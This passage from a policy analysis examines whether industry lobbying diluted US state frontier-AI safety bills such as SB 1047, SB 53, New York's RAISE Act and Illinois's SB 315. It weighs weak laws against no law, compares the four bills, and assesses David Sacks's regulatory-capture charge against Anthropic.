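It is harder to show that the requests caused the cuts. The clearest published example concerns a different kind of law, a bill on disclosing the data used to train AI models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) follows the bill from the first objections to the final text. Opponents complained of vague definitions and weak protection for trade secrets. Committee amendments then narrowed the definition of AI and replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". After further objections in the Senate, new amendments limited the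 bill to generative AI and to the original developer of a system.

Each cut addressed an objection that opponents had just raised, so coincidence is unlikely. Legislators may still have found the objections convincing on their merits, particularly the objection to vague definitions. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

Officials also acknowledge many requests they do not grant. Tran and colleagues describe research by Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a public comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies, unlike legislatures, must answer comments to defend their rules in court, so the proportion may be quite different for bills. Still, a reference to "stakeholder concerns" in a bill analysis may be very weak evidence that those concerns changed the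 bill.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to sponsoring research, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two people labelled each article separately, then discussed their disagreements. Before that discussion, their labels for 35 of the articles had no mechanism in common.

This total is weak evidence on whether industry engagement dilutes catastrophe rules, because many of the instances concerned companies that had allegedly broken or stretched copyright, privacy or competition law, which is unrelated to amending a catastrophe bill. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers picked themselves but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles, perhaps because most lobbying never reaches the news. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show whether any of the mechanisms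 changed regulation.

Two legislatures passed a stronger bill, but in both cases the governor opposed it. Illinois later enacted the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped, so audits, at least, were politically possible. It is much less certain that the stronger laws would have worked. A court might have interpreted SB 1047's duty of reasonable care sensibly, or developers might have spent years litigating its meaning. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, so nobody yet knows whether they will find anything.

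### A weaker law and no law

A law can be weaker than its first draft and still be much better than nothing. Suppose a strict bill would prevent 10 out of every 100 AI catastrophes and a diluted version would prevent 4. If the diluted version has an 80% chance of becoming law, it would prevent 3.2 on average. The strict bill would prevent more only if its chance of becoming law is above 32%.

People who disagree about whether industry engagement dilutes a bill often disagree about how likely the stronger version was to become law, which nobody knows. Someone who thought in September 2025 that Governor Newsom would sign SB 53 with its audit requirement will see the removal of that requirement as a pure loss, while someone who expected another veto will see it as necessary to get a law.

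The companies can also change the odds. Suppose the strict bill had a 50% chance of passing before the largest developers opposed it and a 20% chance afterwards. The sponsor is then right to accept the weaker version, since 3.2 is better than 2. But without the companies' opposition, the strict bill would have prevented 5 on average, so their involvement reduced the expected number prevented by 1.8. Both a sponsor who calls the compromise the best available and a critic who blames the industry for it would be right.

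How much credit a company deserves for endorsing a compromise depends partly on whether it fought the stricter bill. A company that did is partly repairing damage it helped cause, so it has a weaker claim to have improved matters than one that stayed neutral.

The comparison with "no law" is also complicated because a defeated bill can return. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the experts whose report shaped SB 53, which became law a year later. If the state had first enacted a weak law instead of passing a strong bill that was vetoed, the experts might never have met. But a legislature can strengthen a law more easily once companies are used to complying with it. Either effect could be larger than the effect of choosing one draft of a bill over another.

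A first draft is also an imperfect starting point for measuring influence. Sponsors sometimes include a clause they expect to trade away, so its removal can make industry look more influential than it was. The opposite error, missing influence that came before the draft, is probably more serious. In 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. It was the most common answer, followed by direct advocacy with 13. Some experts worried that companies' own safety policies would set the agenda for regulation.

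SB 53 fits that description, since it mainly requires companies to publish and follow a kind of document that they had invented. Comparing drafts of the bill would not reveal this, because no one had to ask for an amendment. The requirement might have been a good idea anyway. The experts spoke before any of the four laws compared below had passed, when there was little regulation to capture, and most of them did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time.

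### Four bills compared

The four main state bills give each side something to cite.

| Bill | Companies' positions | Main changes to the text | Exempt from the heaviest duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed; Anthropic judged the final bill probably worth its costs; xAI supported | Less enforcement before harm; earlier audits | Developers of models below 10^26 operations or $100 million in computing costs | Passed, then vetoed in 2024 |
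| SB 53, California | Anthropic endorsed late; OpenAI asked for substitutes; associations opposed | Audits removed; more developers exempt from the heavier duties | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less | Signed in 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Associations opposed | Audits removed, then the ban on releases that pose unreasonable risk | The same | Signed in 2025, rewritten in 2026 |
| SB 315, Illinois | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed before passage | Audits kept | The same | Signed in 2026 |

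SB 1047, which most of the large developers opposed, is the only one of these bills that failed, and the bill that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed is the only one that made audits law. This doesn't show that developers' support produces stronger laws, because the companies may have supported the bills that required less of them. SB 1047 had the broadest duties, and Newsom might have vetoed it even if no company had written to him.

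Industry support may also be a result of a bill's good prospects rather than their cause. A company that expects a bill to pass has good reason to endorse it, since doing so earns goodwill and perhaps a say in the details. OpenAI and Anthropic may have backed SB 315 because they thought Illinois would pass an audit law with or without their support.

Too much else differed between the bills for the comparison to isolate the companies' influence. Three governors made the decisions, over almost two years in which AI systems became far more capable and the public more worried. There are four cases and at least as many possible explanations, so several explanations fit the table perfectly. The cases also aren't independent, because New York copied much of California's law and Illinois took its definition of catastrophic risk from the same source. Whatever weakened SB 53 in the summer of 2025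 therefore affected all three.

The table also leaves out bills that failed without a vote. In Illinois, Anthropic backed SB 3261 and OpenAI backed SB 3444, but the Senate voted on neither. These failures show that support from one leading developer does not guarantee that a bill will pass.

A better study would collect every state bill on frontier AI, including those that failed, and list each change that anyone requested in writing. Researchers could then compare how often the next version adopted requests from companies and from advocacy groups or universities. They would still miss whatever lobbyists asked for in private. But if legislators granted 60% of the companies' requests and 20% of everyone else's, it would be much harder to believe that the companies were just agreeing with decisions legislators had already made.

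### The charge that safety rules are meant to hurt rivals

While critics of dilution say that companies want rules that are too weak, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of wanting too many. On 14 October 2025 he wrote that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a state "regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

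Sacks was answering a post in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fears about AI. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a later statement quoted by Market Briefs, Amodei spoke of making useful products, being honest about risks and benefits, and working with anyone serious about getting this right.

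The idea behind the charge dates back at least to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued that established companies seek regulation because it keeps new competitors out. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies a related theory to AI. In the theory's usual example, Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competitors on that day. In AI policy, the Baptists would be sincere campaigners, and the bootlegger would be a large developer that could profit from the rules they win.

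A fair test of the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush small competitors is whom each law exempts. SB 53 exempts nearly every start-up and spares smaller frontier developers its heavier duties, so endorsing it would be a poor way to crush them. Anthropic was also not principally responsible for the states' activity. Senator Wiener had introduced SB 1047 without its support, and most state AI bills concern subjects such as deepfakes and hiring.

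The accusation is more plausible for companies just above the threshold, because a fixed cost such as an audit takes a larger share of their revenue. A legislature could remove most of that disadvantage by scaling audit fees with revenue.

These laws do cover Anthropic's large rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to match them. This describes SB 53 quite well, since Anthropic had already published a detailed framework, while xAI's was short and general. But the law is also meant to make careless developers do what careful ones already do. Its effect on competitors therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted safety or an advantage, and the company may well have wanted both.

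Experts did not rate this danger highly in 2024. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those three experts doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had little to protect because they had not yet made a commercial success of their products. The other thought that training runs costing $1 billion kept newcomers out even without regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, nevertheless agrees that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to shut out competitors.

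The point about commercial success is now out of date, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was ahead of OpenAI. A leading company could gain from a rule that slows everyone equally, since its rivals would take longer to catch up. Karpf asks whether such an industry should police itself, even if Amodei's fears are genuine. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation, but not designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Their objection is about who writes the rules, and a legislator could meet it by writing stricter ones than either company proposed.

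In September 2026, Sacks argued that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026)). He also suggested that fears of AI were overblown, telling an interviewer "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)).

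Liability compares badly with SB 53 by Sacks's own test, the effect on start-ups. Product liability normally has no exemption for companies with low revenue, and a judgment that would barely affect Google could bankrupt a start-up. Sacks is right to worry that a government approval system with no exemptions could be worse for start-ups than either, but none of the three state laws requires approval. The outline of legislation that Amodei published on 30 November 2026, as a follow-up to his September essay, would let the government block a model. Sacks's charge is therefore worth reconsidering once that outline becomes a bill and legislators can see whom it exempts.
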